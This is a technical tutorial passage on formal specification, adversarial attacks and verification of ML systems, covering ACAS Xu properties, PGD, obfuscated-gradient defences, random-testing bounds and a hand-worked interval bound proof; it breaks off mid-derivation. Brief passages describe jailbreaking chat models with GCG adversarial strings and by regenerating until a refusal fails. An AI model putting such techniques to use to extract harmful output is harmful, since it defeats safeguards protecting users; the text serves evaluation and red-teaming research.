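The formula for robust safety has three parts that someone must specify before any search or proof can begin: the situations covered, X; the outputs permitted in each, S(x); and the alterations open to the attacker, A(x). *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, defines a model's predictions as safe if they violate none of the specifications given beforehand. Under that definition, a proof of safety is only as useful as the specification it relies on.

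It is easiest to fill in the blanks in this order:

1. Name the harm in terms of people, vehicles or property, without mentioning the model.
2. Trace it back to an output of the model, or a behaviour of the whole system, that would bring it about.
3. State the operating region, meaning the situations in which the requirement applies, with numbers and units.
4. State what an attacker can alter, and by how much.
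5. Decide whether the requirement refers to the true situation or to what the model sees.
6. Record the assumptions that connect the finished formula to the harm.

If analysts start at step 4, with a perturbation set chosen because the available tool supports it, they often get a robustness figure that nobody can connect to a harm.

### A collision-avoidance system made of 45 networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Engineers built a prototype that replaces the table with neural networks of less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten requirements for the prototype and tried to prove them with a verifier of the same name.

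Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder) in feet, the angle θ to the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, the intruder's heading ψ relative to that heading, and the two aircraft's speeds in feet per second. Angles are measured counter-clockwise in radians, between −π and π. The network returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The previous advisory and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network the system uses. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ from 0 to 100 seconds.

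The obvious harm is a mid-air collision, which traces back to a "clear of conflict" advisory when an intruder is close and approaching. An unnecessary turn is a lesser harm and traces back to a turn advisory when no intruder is near. Three of the ten properties, with their published numbers, look like this:

| Property | In words | Inputs covered | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; own speed ≥ 1,145; intruder's speed ≤ 60 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest score |
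| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer, the network does not advise "clear of conflict" | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; own speed ≥ 980; intruder's speed ≥ 960 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score |

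A verifier searches for an input that violates the property. If c is the score for "clear of conflict" and y₁ to y₄ are the scores for the four turns, an input violates property 3 when it lies in the region and c ≤ yᵢ for every i from 1 to 4. If no such input exists, the property holds.

Property 3 defines "directly ahead" as within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, to either side. It defines "coming closer" as a heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of straight towards the aircraft, but on one side only. Because the angle wraps round at π, the formula omits intruders that are the same amount off course in the other direction, with headings between −π and −3.10. The property also applies only very late in the encounter. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second from passing. In that time a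 strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees, so a proof of property 3 is weak evidence that the network gives a warning in time. Any turn also satisfies the property, even one in the wrong direction.

### The requirement that 35 networks violated

Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on 36 networks, leaving out the nine for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Reluplex reported a violation on 35 of them. They write that this was "later determined to be acceptable behavior", which suggests that the fault was in the specification rather than the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away.

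The situation in property 2 may be more urgent than its wording suggests. A distance of 55,948 feet is about 17 kilometres, but an aircraft flying at 1,145 feet per second covers it in 49 seconds, and the property doesn't specify the intruder's direction, so the intruder may be straight ahead. A bias towards the last advisory explains why "clear of conflict" is not the best option. But property 2 forbids only that it be the worst, and the bias explains less well why it would rank below turns in both directions.

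The figure of 35 is probably also slightly too high. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced a faster verifier called Neurify, reports that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples on two networks that satisfied the property, which would leave 33.

Property 8 also failed, on the one network it covers, but the specialists reached the opposite verdict. In the counterexample, the network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already found the same discrepancy, so the specialists planned to retrain the network. They could use the table as a reference because it was independent of both the network and the property.

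A counterexample shows only that the model and the specification conflict, or that the tool has a bug, and a person must decide which to change. If the specification is always the one changed, no failure can ever count against the model, so the reason for changing it should be one that would have been convincing before the test. Property 2 could be repaired by borrowing from property 8, which already permits the network to repeat its last advisory. The repaired version would require the lowest score to belong either to "clear of conflict" or to the previous advisory. This is stricter in one way, because it restricts the best option, whereas the original restricts only the worst, and the networks might fail it for reasons that matter.

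### Adding an attacker

None of the ten properties includes an attacker, and all of them refer to the numbers the network receives. Suppose that someone can forge the intruder's reported position, moving the distance by up to 300 feet and the angle θ by up to 0.02 radians. If property 3 is meant to apply to the true situation, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" on any reading that a true head-on encounter could produce. The region for those two inputs grows to

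1,200 ≤ ρ ≤ 2,100 and −0.08 ≤ θ ≤ 0.08.

The permitted outputs are the same throughout the original region, so nothing else needs to change and an ordinary verifier can check the result. If the attacker instead flies a real drone at the aircraft, the readings are true and the original region is the right one.

Enlarged regions can overlap even when their properties require different advisories. Properties 5 and 6 apply to the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a τ of 0. Property 5 requires "strong right" when an intruder approaches from the left at 250 to 400 feet, with θ between 0.2 and 0.4 radians. Property 6 requires "clear of conflict" from 12,000 feet outward, with θ at least 0.7 radians to either side. An attacker who could change the measured distance by 5,800 feet and the angle by 0.15 radians could produce a reading of 6,200 feet and 0.55 radians in either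 situation. No network could then satisfy both enlarged properties.

The attacker may also be able to influence which network runs, which an attacker model limited to the five inputs does not cover. Property 3 does not apply to the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and τ is 60, 80 or 100 seconds, presumably because the aircraft are then well separated in height. A forged altitude that raises τ from 0 to 60 seconds would make the system use one of these networks.

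The assumptions recorded for property 3 would therefore be that the altitude is genuine, the installed network is identical to the verified one, the verifier's rounding errors are harmless, and following the advice prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues left the last of these to future work, and flight simulations test it better than checking one advisory at a time.

### Three parts of an attack

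Different papers describe attackers in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce many of these descriptions to one scheme. Given an input x, the attacker needs an input x* that meets three constraints:

- Admissibility: x* belongs to a stated set of allowed inputs.
- Distance: a measure μ(x, x*) of the difference between the two stays within a limit α.
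- Target behaviour: the model's behaviour at x* counts as a success for the attacker, for instance because its error reaches a level β.

If such an x* exists, the model fails at x. The admissibility and distance conditions define the perturbation set, and the target behaviour is the negation of the specification.

| | Norm-bounded attack on a photograph | Change of lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | Every pixel value stays between 0 and 255 | A renderer can produce the image from a description of the scene |
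| Distance | No pixel value changes by more than 8 | The sun's height in the description changes by at most 10 degrees |
| Target behaviour | The label changes | The car comes too close to an obstacle |

The renderer is a program that turns a scene description, such as the positions of objects and the light, into a picture. A change in lighting is measured as the distance between two descriptions rather than two pictures, so a small change can alter every pixel considerably. The target behaviour can be chosen independently of the kind of change. For example, a test could check whether a norm-bounded attack makes the car come too close, or whether a change of lighting alters a label. Stating the three parts separately helps because two suppliers who both claim robustness "to 8 steps" may have tested for different failures.

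The shape of the perturbation set can matter more than its size. Neurify's developers checked a network that steers a car from camera images, requiring the steering angle to stay within 30 degrees of its original value. Neurify found violations at all ten test images when every pixel could change independently by up to 10 units, but it proved the requirement at all ten when the attacker could change only the brightness, by up to the same amount. With brightness changes of up to 100 units, it found violations at seven. Ten images is a very small sample. The 30-degree tolerance may also be too loose, since a car that steers 30 degrees off course can leave the road while meeting the specification.

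### How large a change to allow

The size limit should come from the deployment setting, for example from the known error of a sensor or the power of a transmitter that could forge its signal. Copying the limit from an earlier paper makes results comparable but doesn't establish what the attacker can do. A single limit for several inputs also makes sense only if they are on a common scale. In ACAS Xu, a limit of 0.1 on the unscaled inputs would allow a negligible change of a tenth of a foot in distance but a change of nearly six degrees in an angle measured in radians.

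Even on a common scale, one limit rarely suits every input. Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. A change of 0.05 was enough to alter the advisory at one point, while no change up to 0.1 could alter it at three others. They concluded that acceptable limits would have to be set separately for each point. As with the car at 24 metres, a low limit is harmless where both advisories are safe.

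For images, adjusting the size limit on changes cannot fix an unsuitable measure of distance. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change in all the usual norms. A limit large enough to allow the shifted image also allows images that look obviously different from the original.

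### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that assumed the attacker receives a random, correctly labelled input and may change it only slightly. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, but when Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make an indistinguishable change, they found none.

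Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally may crop the picture or film it off a television, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise the guards don't find suspicious. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera.

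Gilmer and colleagues supported this with a small experiment on handwritten digits. The best defence at the time withstood changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, but drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled it after a median of six attempts, without access to the model's parameters. They also observed that many defences increase the number of errors on ordinary inputs, so an attacker who submits ordinary images until the model misclassifies one would do better against the defended model than against the original.

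Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this in the paper itself. He thinks the ordinary test set represents deployment no better than the attacked one, and that for security the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He recommends weighting accuracy on the two sets by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison he cites, a defence was worth the loss in ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

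Another reply is that small changes were never meant to portray real attackers. Goodfellow and two colleagues intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions seemed not to carry over. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks* gives a more mundane reason for the popularity of small changes: they fit into one short equation and require no knowledge of the application.

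The objection casts serious doubt on a passed verification but much less on a failed one. An attacker with more freedom can usually do whatever a restricted one can, so a model that fails against small changes will also fail against an attacker who is allowed larger ones. This assumes the attacker can make the change precisely enough, which may not be possible with paint on a sign. A proof that a model withstands small changes does not show that it withstands larger ones. The objection is strongest for images, sound, text and software. For inputs like ACAS Xu's distances and speeds, a small bounded change is a fair description of measurement error, whether or not an attacker caused it.

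When the attacker has to preserve something, the specification can state that directly. Neurify's developers required of three detectors of malicious phone apps that adding permissions to a malicious app, without changing what it does, must not make the detector classify it as harmless. A malware author could really add permissions this way, although Gilmer and colleagues would object that the same author could also rewrite the code.

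### "How do you specify a car?"

The ACAS Xu properties were easy to write because other equipment had already done the perceiving, so the network's inputs were distances, angles and speeds. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks how anyone would specify "a car" for a network that receives pixels. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, consider the requirement that a vehicle detect and avoid every pedestrian. Its precondition has to pick out every image that contains a pedestrian, in any weather and from any camera angle. Anyone who could write that condition exactly would already have a perfect pedestrian detector and would not need the network.

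Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose to write the condition in the terms of a simulator. The simulator g turns a description s of a scene, including the number and positions of the pedestrians, into an image g(s). The perception network p has to recover the description from the image:

for all s in S: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

Here S is the set of all scenes the simulator accepts, and ε is an error small enough for the rest of the system to tolerate. A separate component decides how to drive. It receives positions instead of pixels, so one can write its requirements in the style of ACAS Xu. A proof would cover every scene the simulator can draw, including those no tester thought of. But the specification now defines a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws for one. The paper cites a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, and a simulator that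 never produces such glare would leave that case out. The approach also requires a logical description of the simulator, which is future work. The paper's example uses black-and-white images with obstacles one pixel wide. A short formula can describe such an obstacle without any simulator, so the example does not test the difficult case.

Generative models could replace a hand-built simulator. Dolcetti and colleagues mention work in which researchers train a network to turn states, such as a vehicle's position, into plausible camera images, and then obtain guarantees that cover every image it can generate. Because the generator is also a neural network, a verifier can in principle treat it and the perception network as one larger network. But nobody can show that the generator produces every image the real camera might record, so the full set of possible camera images remains as impossible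 to specify as it was for the classifier alone.

Seshia recommends starting from the behaviour of the whole system. For automatic emergency braking, the requirement is

G (dist(own vehicle, obstacle) > Δ),

where G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula does not mention pixels or labels. The analysis first replaces the network with a simpler function and uses it to find out where a perception error would matter. It then looks for errors by the real network in those situations. When Seshia and colleagues did this for an image classifier in a simulated braking system, they found one misclassification of no concern and another that was a real hazard. A count of errors on test images would have treated the two alike.

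A system-level requirement is the best starting point of the three because it specifies the harm and shows which errors cause it. It still requires a description of the images, so in practice it has to be combined with a simulator or a generator and shares their gaps. It also requires assumptions about other road users, because a parked car violates Seshia's formula when another driver reverses into it.

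### Common mistakes

Easy checks can catch many faulty specifications before anyone runs a long proof, though other mistakes appear only later. It helps to try proving the opposite of the required output over the same region, to check the specification against a model that ignores its input, and to run a few cases whose correct answer is certain.

| Mistake | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| The region is empty, for example because somebody wrote ψ ≥ 177.6 in degrees for an input in radians | The verifier proves the requirement almost at once, and proves its opposite too |
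| Somebody took the highest score for the best when the lowest wins | Cases that the model handles correctly turn up as counterexamples |
| The region has a gap, as where ψ wraps round at π | The proof succeeds, but tests just outside the stated limits fail |
| The requirement forbids acceptable behaviour, as property 2 seems to | Nearly every model fails, and specialists see no danger in the counterexamples |
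| The requirement permits useless behaviour | A car that always brakes passes |
| Two requirements conflict once the attacker's changes are included | Retraining that cures one violation brings back the other |
| The attacker model leaves out a route, such as a forged altitude | An attack succeeds although every proof is valid |
| The perturbation set includes changes that alter the right answer | People who look at the altered inputs disagree with the answer the specification demands |

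## Searching for violations with attacks and random tests

Once someone has specified the permitted outputs and the attacker's powers, the easiest way to test a model is to search for an input that violates the specification. A tester can use an attack, which uses knowledge of the model to guide the search towards a failure, or random tests, which draw inputs from the expected conditions of use and count the failures.

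### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast some objective rises as each pixel value rises. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's parameters. The attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image:

1. Pick a random image in the photograph's perturbation set.
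2. Compute the gradient of the objective at that image.
3. Move every pixel value one small step in the direction that raises the objective.
4. If a value has left the perturbation set, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often a hundred times or more, checking each new image for a failure.
6. Start again from another random image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round as

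xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₖ)) ),

where xₖ is the image after k rounds, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the objective, α is the step size and Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the attacker may shift it by up to 8, and α is 0.8. If the value has climbed to 107.6, the next step takes it to 108.4 and the projection returns it to 108.

A common objective for the search is the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. It turns positive when the predicted label becomes wrong. A true-or-false test of whether the label is wrong wouldn't work as the objective because it has no slope for the search to follow.

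### Aiming the search at the harm

To search for violations of a safety specification, the tester keeps the procedure and replaces the objective. If zᵢ(x′) is the model's score for label i, the new objective is

v(x′) = (highest zᵢ(x′) among forbidden labels) − (highest zᵢ(x′) among permitted labels).

The model violates the specification when v is positive. For a model that outputs something other than labels, the tester can search for the input that minimizes the safety margin g from the braking example.

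The two objectives can lead to different inputs. Suppose an attacker sticks a tinted film over a stop sign and controls only its tint δ, from −1 to 1. The car stops for "stop" and "no entry", so the specification permits both labels and forbids "80 km/h". The scores are 6 for "stop", 4 + 4δ for "no entry" and 2 − 5δ for "80 km/h".

| Tint δ | "stop" | "no entry" | "80 km/h" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
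| −1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | "80 km/h" |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | "stop" |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | −3 | "no entry" |

At δ = 0, "no entry" has the second-highest score, two points below the highest, so a search for any wrong label raises δ to close the gap. With steps of 0.4, it moves through 0.4 and 0.8, and the projection then limits δ to 1, where the label is wrong but the car still stops. The specification-directed search also starts at δ = 0, where v = 2 − 6 = −4. Because v rises as δ falls, this search moves through −0.4 and −0.8 to −1, where v = 7 − 6 = 1 and the car drives on.

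Random starting points help the first search only partly. It moves towards "80 km/h" if it starts below δ = −0.22, which happens 39% of the time. But *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) notes that a search for wrong labels can stop at the first one it finds. A tester who lets it stop there records this photograph as one error and may never learn that the search could also have reached the dangerous label.

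Counting errors over many photographs has the same problem. Here are invented results for two models, each attacked on 1,000 photographs of stop signs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack can produce only "no entry" | 98 | 20 |
| Attack can produce "80 km/h" | 2 | 40 |
| Error rate under attack | 10% | 6% |
| Specification violated | 0.2% | 4% |

Model B has the better robustness score and causes twenty times as many dangerous misreadings.

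*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) represents how harmful each error is with a cost matrix, a table that assigns a cost to each pair of true label and wrong label. In malware detection, classifying a malicious program as harmless gets a high cost, while classifying a harmless program as malicious may get none. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that labels a malignant tumour as benign. The paper proves that ignoring harmless errors never shrinks, and can enlarge, the perturbation a model can provably withstand.

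A cost matrix is still a crude specification because it gives a misread stop sign the same cost in an empty car park as at a busy junction. Zhang and Evans also add up the costs of all the wrong labels an attacker could reach from one image. The attacker can get only one label at a time, so the largest cost is probably better than the sum for judging safety.

### What a failed search leaves open

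A violation refutes the claim if the input lies in the perturbation set and the deployed system could receive it. For example, a camera delivers whole-number pixel values, so if the violating input has a pixel value of 107.6, the tester has to round it and run the model again.

A failed search doesn't show how many violations remain, and it can miss one even in a very simple model. Gowal and colleagues describe a classifier with one input and three labels in which only one wrong label is reachable. The margin rises in both directions from the original input but becomes positive in only one. A random start sends the search in the other direction half the time, so two starts find the error with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. They propose running a separate search for each wrong label. For models whose scores are linear in the input, they prove that this always finds the worst case if the perturbation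 set is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. They offer no such guarantee for deep networks.

Mądry and colleagues had reason to think PGD misses little in practice. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, the final objective values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that isolated worse inputs might exist. Their adversarially trained model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy under their attacks. Two years later Gowal and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 44.03% at the same limit of 8/255, so the first estimate was slightly too high.

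### Defences that hid their gradients

Many other estimates from the period were badly wrong. In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot encouraged researchers to use their library of standard attacks. They wrote that high accuracy against one of these attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong", but within a year this claim was hard to justify.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers proposing these defences claimed that they withstood an attacker who knows the model's parameters, but gave no proof. Seven of the defences appeared robust because their gradients gave the attack no useful direction for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples still existed.

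For example, a defence may round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classification. A tiny change in the input then usually has no effect on the rounded image, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences by running them normally to obtain the scores, then computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many rounds. Against defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. A third group of defences ran the image through a long chain of computations that made gradients vanish or explode. For these, they rewrote the problem in terms of a different variable.

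They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the attacker limits specified for each defence. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defences and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. Some of these defences were meant to work alongside adversarial training, but the figures are for each defence alone. The two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients both used forms of adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

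Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs, which a buyer can look for in a supplier's test report:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker who sees only the outputs does better than one who knows the parameters.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A much larger perturbation limit doesn't raise the success rate.
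- An attack with no limit at all fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.

Each of these means the search is working badly, because a competent attacker should never do worse with more information, more steps or more freedom.

### Rules for a credible attack

The following year, several of the same researchers and others wrote a guide for evaluators, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They put most weight on adaptive attacks, which a tester designs against a particular defence after studying how it works. An off-the-shelf attack, however strong, was tuned on older defences. They consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

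The guide assumes that the attacker knows the defence's design, and allows secrets only if the defender can easily replace them and nobody can extract them by querying the system. Testers should also check that doubling an attack's rounds does not raise its success rate, try attacks that need no gradients, and transfer adversarial examples from a similar undefended model.

Evaluators should also combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a model on half the images and a second fools it on the other half. Either attack alone leaves the model with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the one that works on each image reduces accuracy to 0%.

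Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their checklist as a pass-or-fail test of a defence. They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defences don't.

Later results support their caution about standard settings. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares several objectives for PGD and finds none reliable on its own. Switching between two of them during one run lowered measured accuracy by a further 1.05 to 1.39 percentage points on average, depending on the pair. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Xin and colleagues still describe defences without proofs as caught in an "everlasting arms race" with new adaptive attacks. An accuracy figure from an attack is therefore best read as the lowest accuracy anyone had achieved by a certain date.

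### No failures in 3,000 trials

Random tests do give a bound, although on a different quantity. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials under the conditions of normal use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 random tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

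This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, even without an attacker. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 further attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A chatbot normally picks each word at random according to probabilities it computes, so a user who keeps pressing "regenerate" on the same prompt can get dangerous instructions after 999 refusals.

An attacker who chooses the inputs can cause failures more often than the rate measured in random tests, as with the camera that misreads one sign in a million. A random tint produces "80 km/h" one time in ten, but δ = −1 produces it every time. The rate is also reliable only if the trials resemble actual use and the tester recognises each failure. Recognising failures is harder when a fallible judge has to read text.

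Showing that a failure rate is very low by random testing takes an enormous number of trials. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company that considers one crash worse than the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. They estimate that the company would need at least 100 million miles of test driving to show a crash rate below one per 100 million miles. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without a crash.

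### Finding and estimating rare failures

Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of trials by testing mostly in situations where failure is likely. They found these situations with a second network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The finished system fails too rarely to train this network, so they trained it on records of earlier versions from the same training run, which failed more often and, they assumed, in similar ways.

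They tried it on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on a simulated humanoid body, which failed if it fell over. Each figure is the median over five trained systems:

| | Random trials to find one failure | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The humanoid had trained on about 300,000 trials. A tester who ran 10,000 random trials on it would have a 91% chance of seeing no failure.

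Testing in difficult situations inflates the failure count, so an estimate of the ordinary failure rate has to correct for it. The technique is importance sampling. Suppose 1% of tracks have a sharp bend, the car crashes on one in a hundred of those, and it never crashes elsewhere. The true rate is one in 10,000, and 1,000 random trials would probably show nothing. A tester who instead runs half of the 1,000 trials on tracks with sharp bends can expect five crashes. These tracks appear fifty times as often as they should, so each crash counts for only a fiftieth:

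5 × (1/50) / 1,000 = 1/10,000.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimated failure rate varies least when the tester picks each situation in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability. Using their predictor's estimates of that probability, they needed 750 trials to get within a factor of three of the racing car's true failure rate with 95% reliability, compared with 11,000 random trials. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 trials, compared with 510,000 random ones.

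If the finished system fails in a way that earlier versions never did, the predictor may steer the tests away from that failure, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues also restrict their search to situations that could arise in ordinary use, so the resulting failure rate covers accidents but not attacks that create situations outside that range.

Testing a language model allows a shortcut that testing a car does not, because the model computes a probability for every possible next word. A developer can multiply these probabilities to find how likely a particular forbidden text is, without waiting for it to appear. If the text has twelve words and the model gives each a probability of 0.2, the whole text has a probability of 0.2¹², or about one in 240 million. That is too rare to turn up in an ordinary test, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could produce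 it. However, the same dangerous instructions can be worded in countless ways, and nobody can list them all and add up their probabilities.

An attacker can also look for a prompt that makes the forbidden text likely. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel values can, so the search swaps whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses gradients to choose the swaps and builds a string of characters that tends to make the model comply when added to a request. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) includes GCG among the attacks it compares in its study of what safety benchmarks measure.

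### Does a better robustness score mean a safer model?

Ren and colleagues worried that developers could present ordinary improvements in ability as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. To find out which benchmarks allow this, they gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on the direction in which results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning varied most. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to measure capability.

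| Benchmark | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 0.66 |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people devised to get past refusals | −0.31 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined | −0.43 |
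| GCG | Jailbreaks from gradient search | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 0.98 |
| PGD on ImageNet | Photographs altered by up to 8/255 | −0.42 |

A developer can improve scores on ANLI or ImageNet-A just by building a more capable model. AdvGLUE's alterations made almost no difference to the correlation between scores and capability, which was already 0.62 on the unaltered questions. Resistance to jailbreaks and PGD attacks did not rise with capability.

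ANLI and ImageNet-A have correct answers that a more capable model is more likely to know, while resisting a jailbreak depends on whether the developer trained the model to refuse. This is a likelier reason for the difference between the two groups than whether the attacks are fixed or adapt to their target. Ren and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation when they distinguish static from dynamic attacks, but their jailbreak prompts were also fixed in advance and transferred from other models.

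The negative correlations are also weaker evidence than the positive ones. With 26 models, a correlation has to be beyond roughly ±0.39 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the results for GCG and human jailbreaks are compatible with no relationship. Several of the models also come from the same families, which makes the effective sample smaller. The PGD result covers 63 classifiers, but all of them had undergone adversarial training, which often lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in the strength of that training would produce a negative correlation by themselves.

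A more basic objection is that a benchmark can track capability and still measure safety. A car that recognises more pedestrians is safer, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that such a benchmark may capture a real safety property, and argue that researchers should work on problems that larger models will not solve anyway. That is good advice for someone funding research, but it matters less to someone approving a car, who needs to know whether the model violates the specification, regardless of whether its developers improved it through safety research or a bigger training run.

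The correlations also come from models of early 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating them as training methods change. A capable model trained since then specifically to resist jailbreaks could change the jailbreak figures considerably.

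## Proving that a single network meets both requirements

A search for violations can miss one however long it runs, so showing that a network has none requires a proof that covers every permitted input. A verifier takes a neural network, a set of inputs and a forbidden region of outputs. The input set is usually a box, which gives a lowest and a highest value for each input variable. The verifier tries to prove that no input in the set leads to an output in the forbidden region.

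The calculation is the same whatever the box represents. A box around one photograph of a stop sign can represent all the images an attacker could make by shifting each pixel value by up to 8 steps. For ACAS Xu, the box can represent an operating range, such as distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with no attacker involved.

The forbidden region depends on the requirement. Local robustness forbids an output if any other label scores at least as high as the original one. A safety specification forbids it only if a harmful label scores at least as high as every permitted one. A proof of robustness is therefore also a proof of safety, as long as the original label is permitted.

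Since 2020, developers of such verifiers have compared their tools at an annual contest called VNN-COMP. The contest uses one file format, VNN-LIB, for both kinds of requirement (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the requirement, so a result of "sat" (satisfiable) means the verifier reports a violation. "Unsat" means that no violation exists and the network meets the requirement.

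### A proof by hand

Many networks alternate between weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A very small example has two inputs and two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the requirement is y ≥ 0.1. This box of inputs could be the operating range of two sensors, or every reading an attacker can produce by shifting the true values, 1.0 and 0.2, by up to 0.1 each.

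The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.0.
2. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
3. The lowest value for y is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and the highest is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8.

The range from 0 to 0.8 includes values below 0.1, so the verifier must return "unknown". But y cannot be 0, because x₁ would have to be 0.9 to minimize h₁ and 1.1 to maximize h₂ at once. The intervals don't record that both sums contain the same x₁.

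Linear bound propagation keeps that information by writing each value as a formula in the inputs. Since both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged here,

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂,

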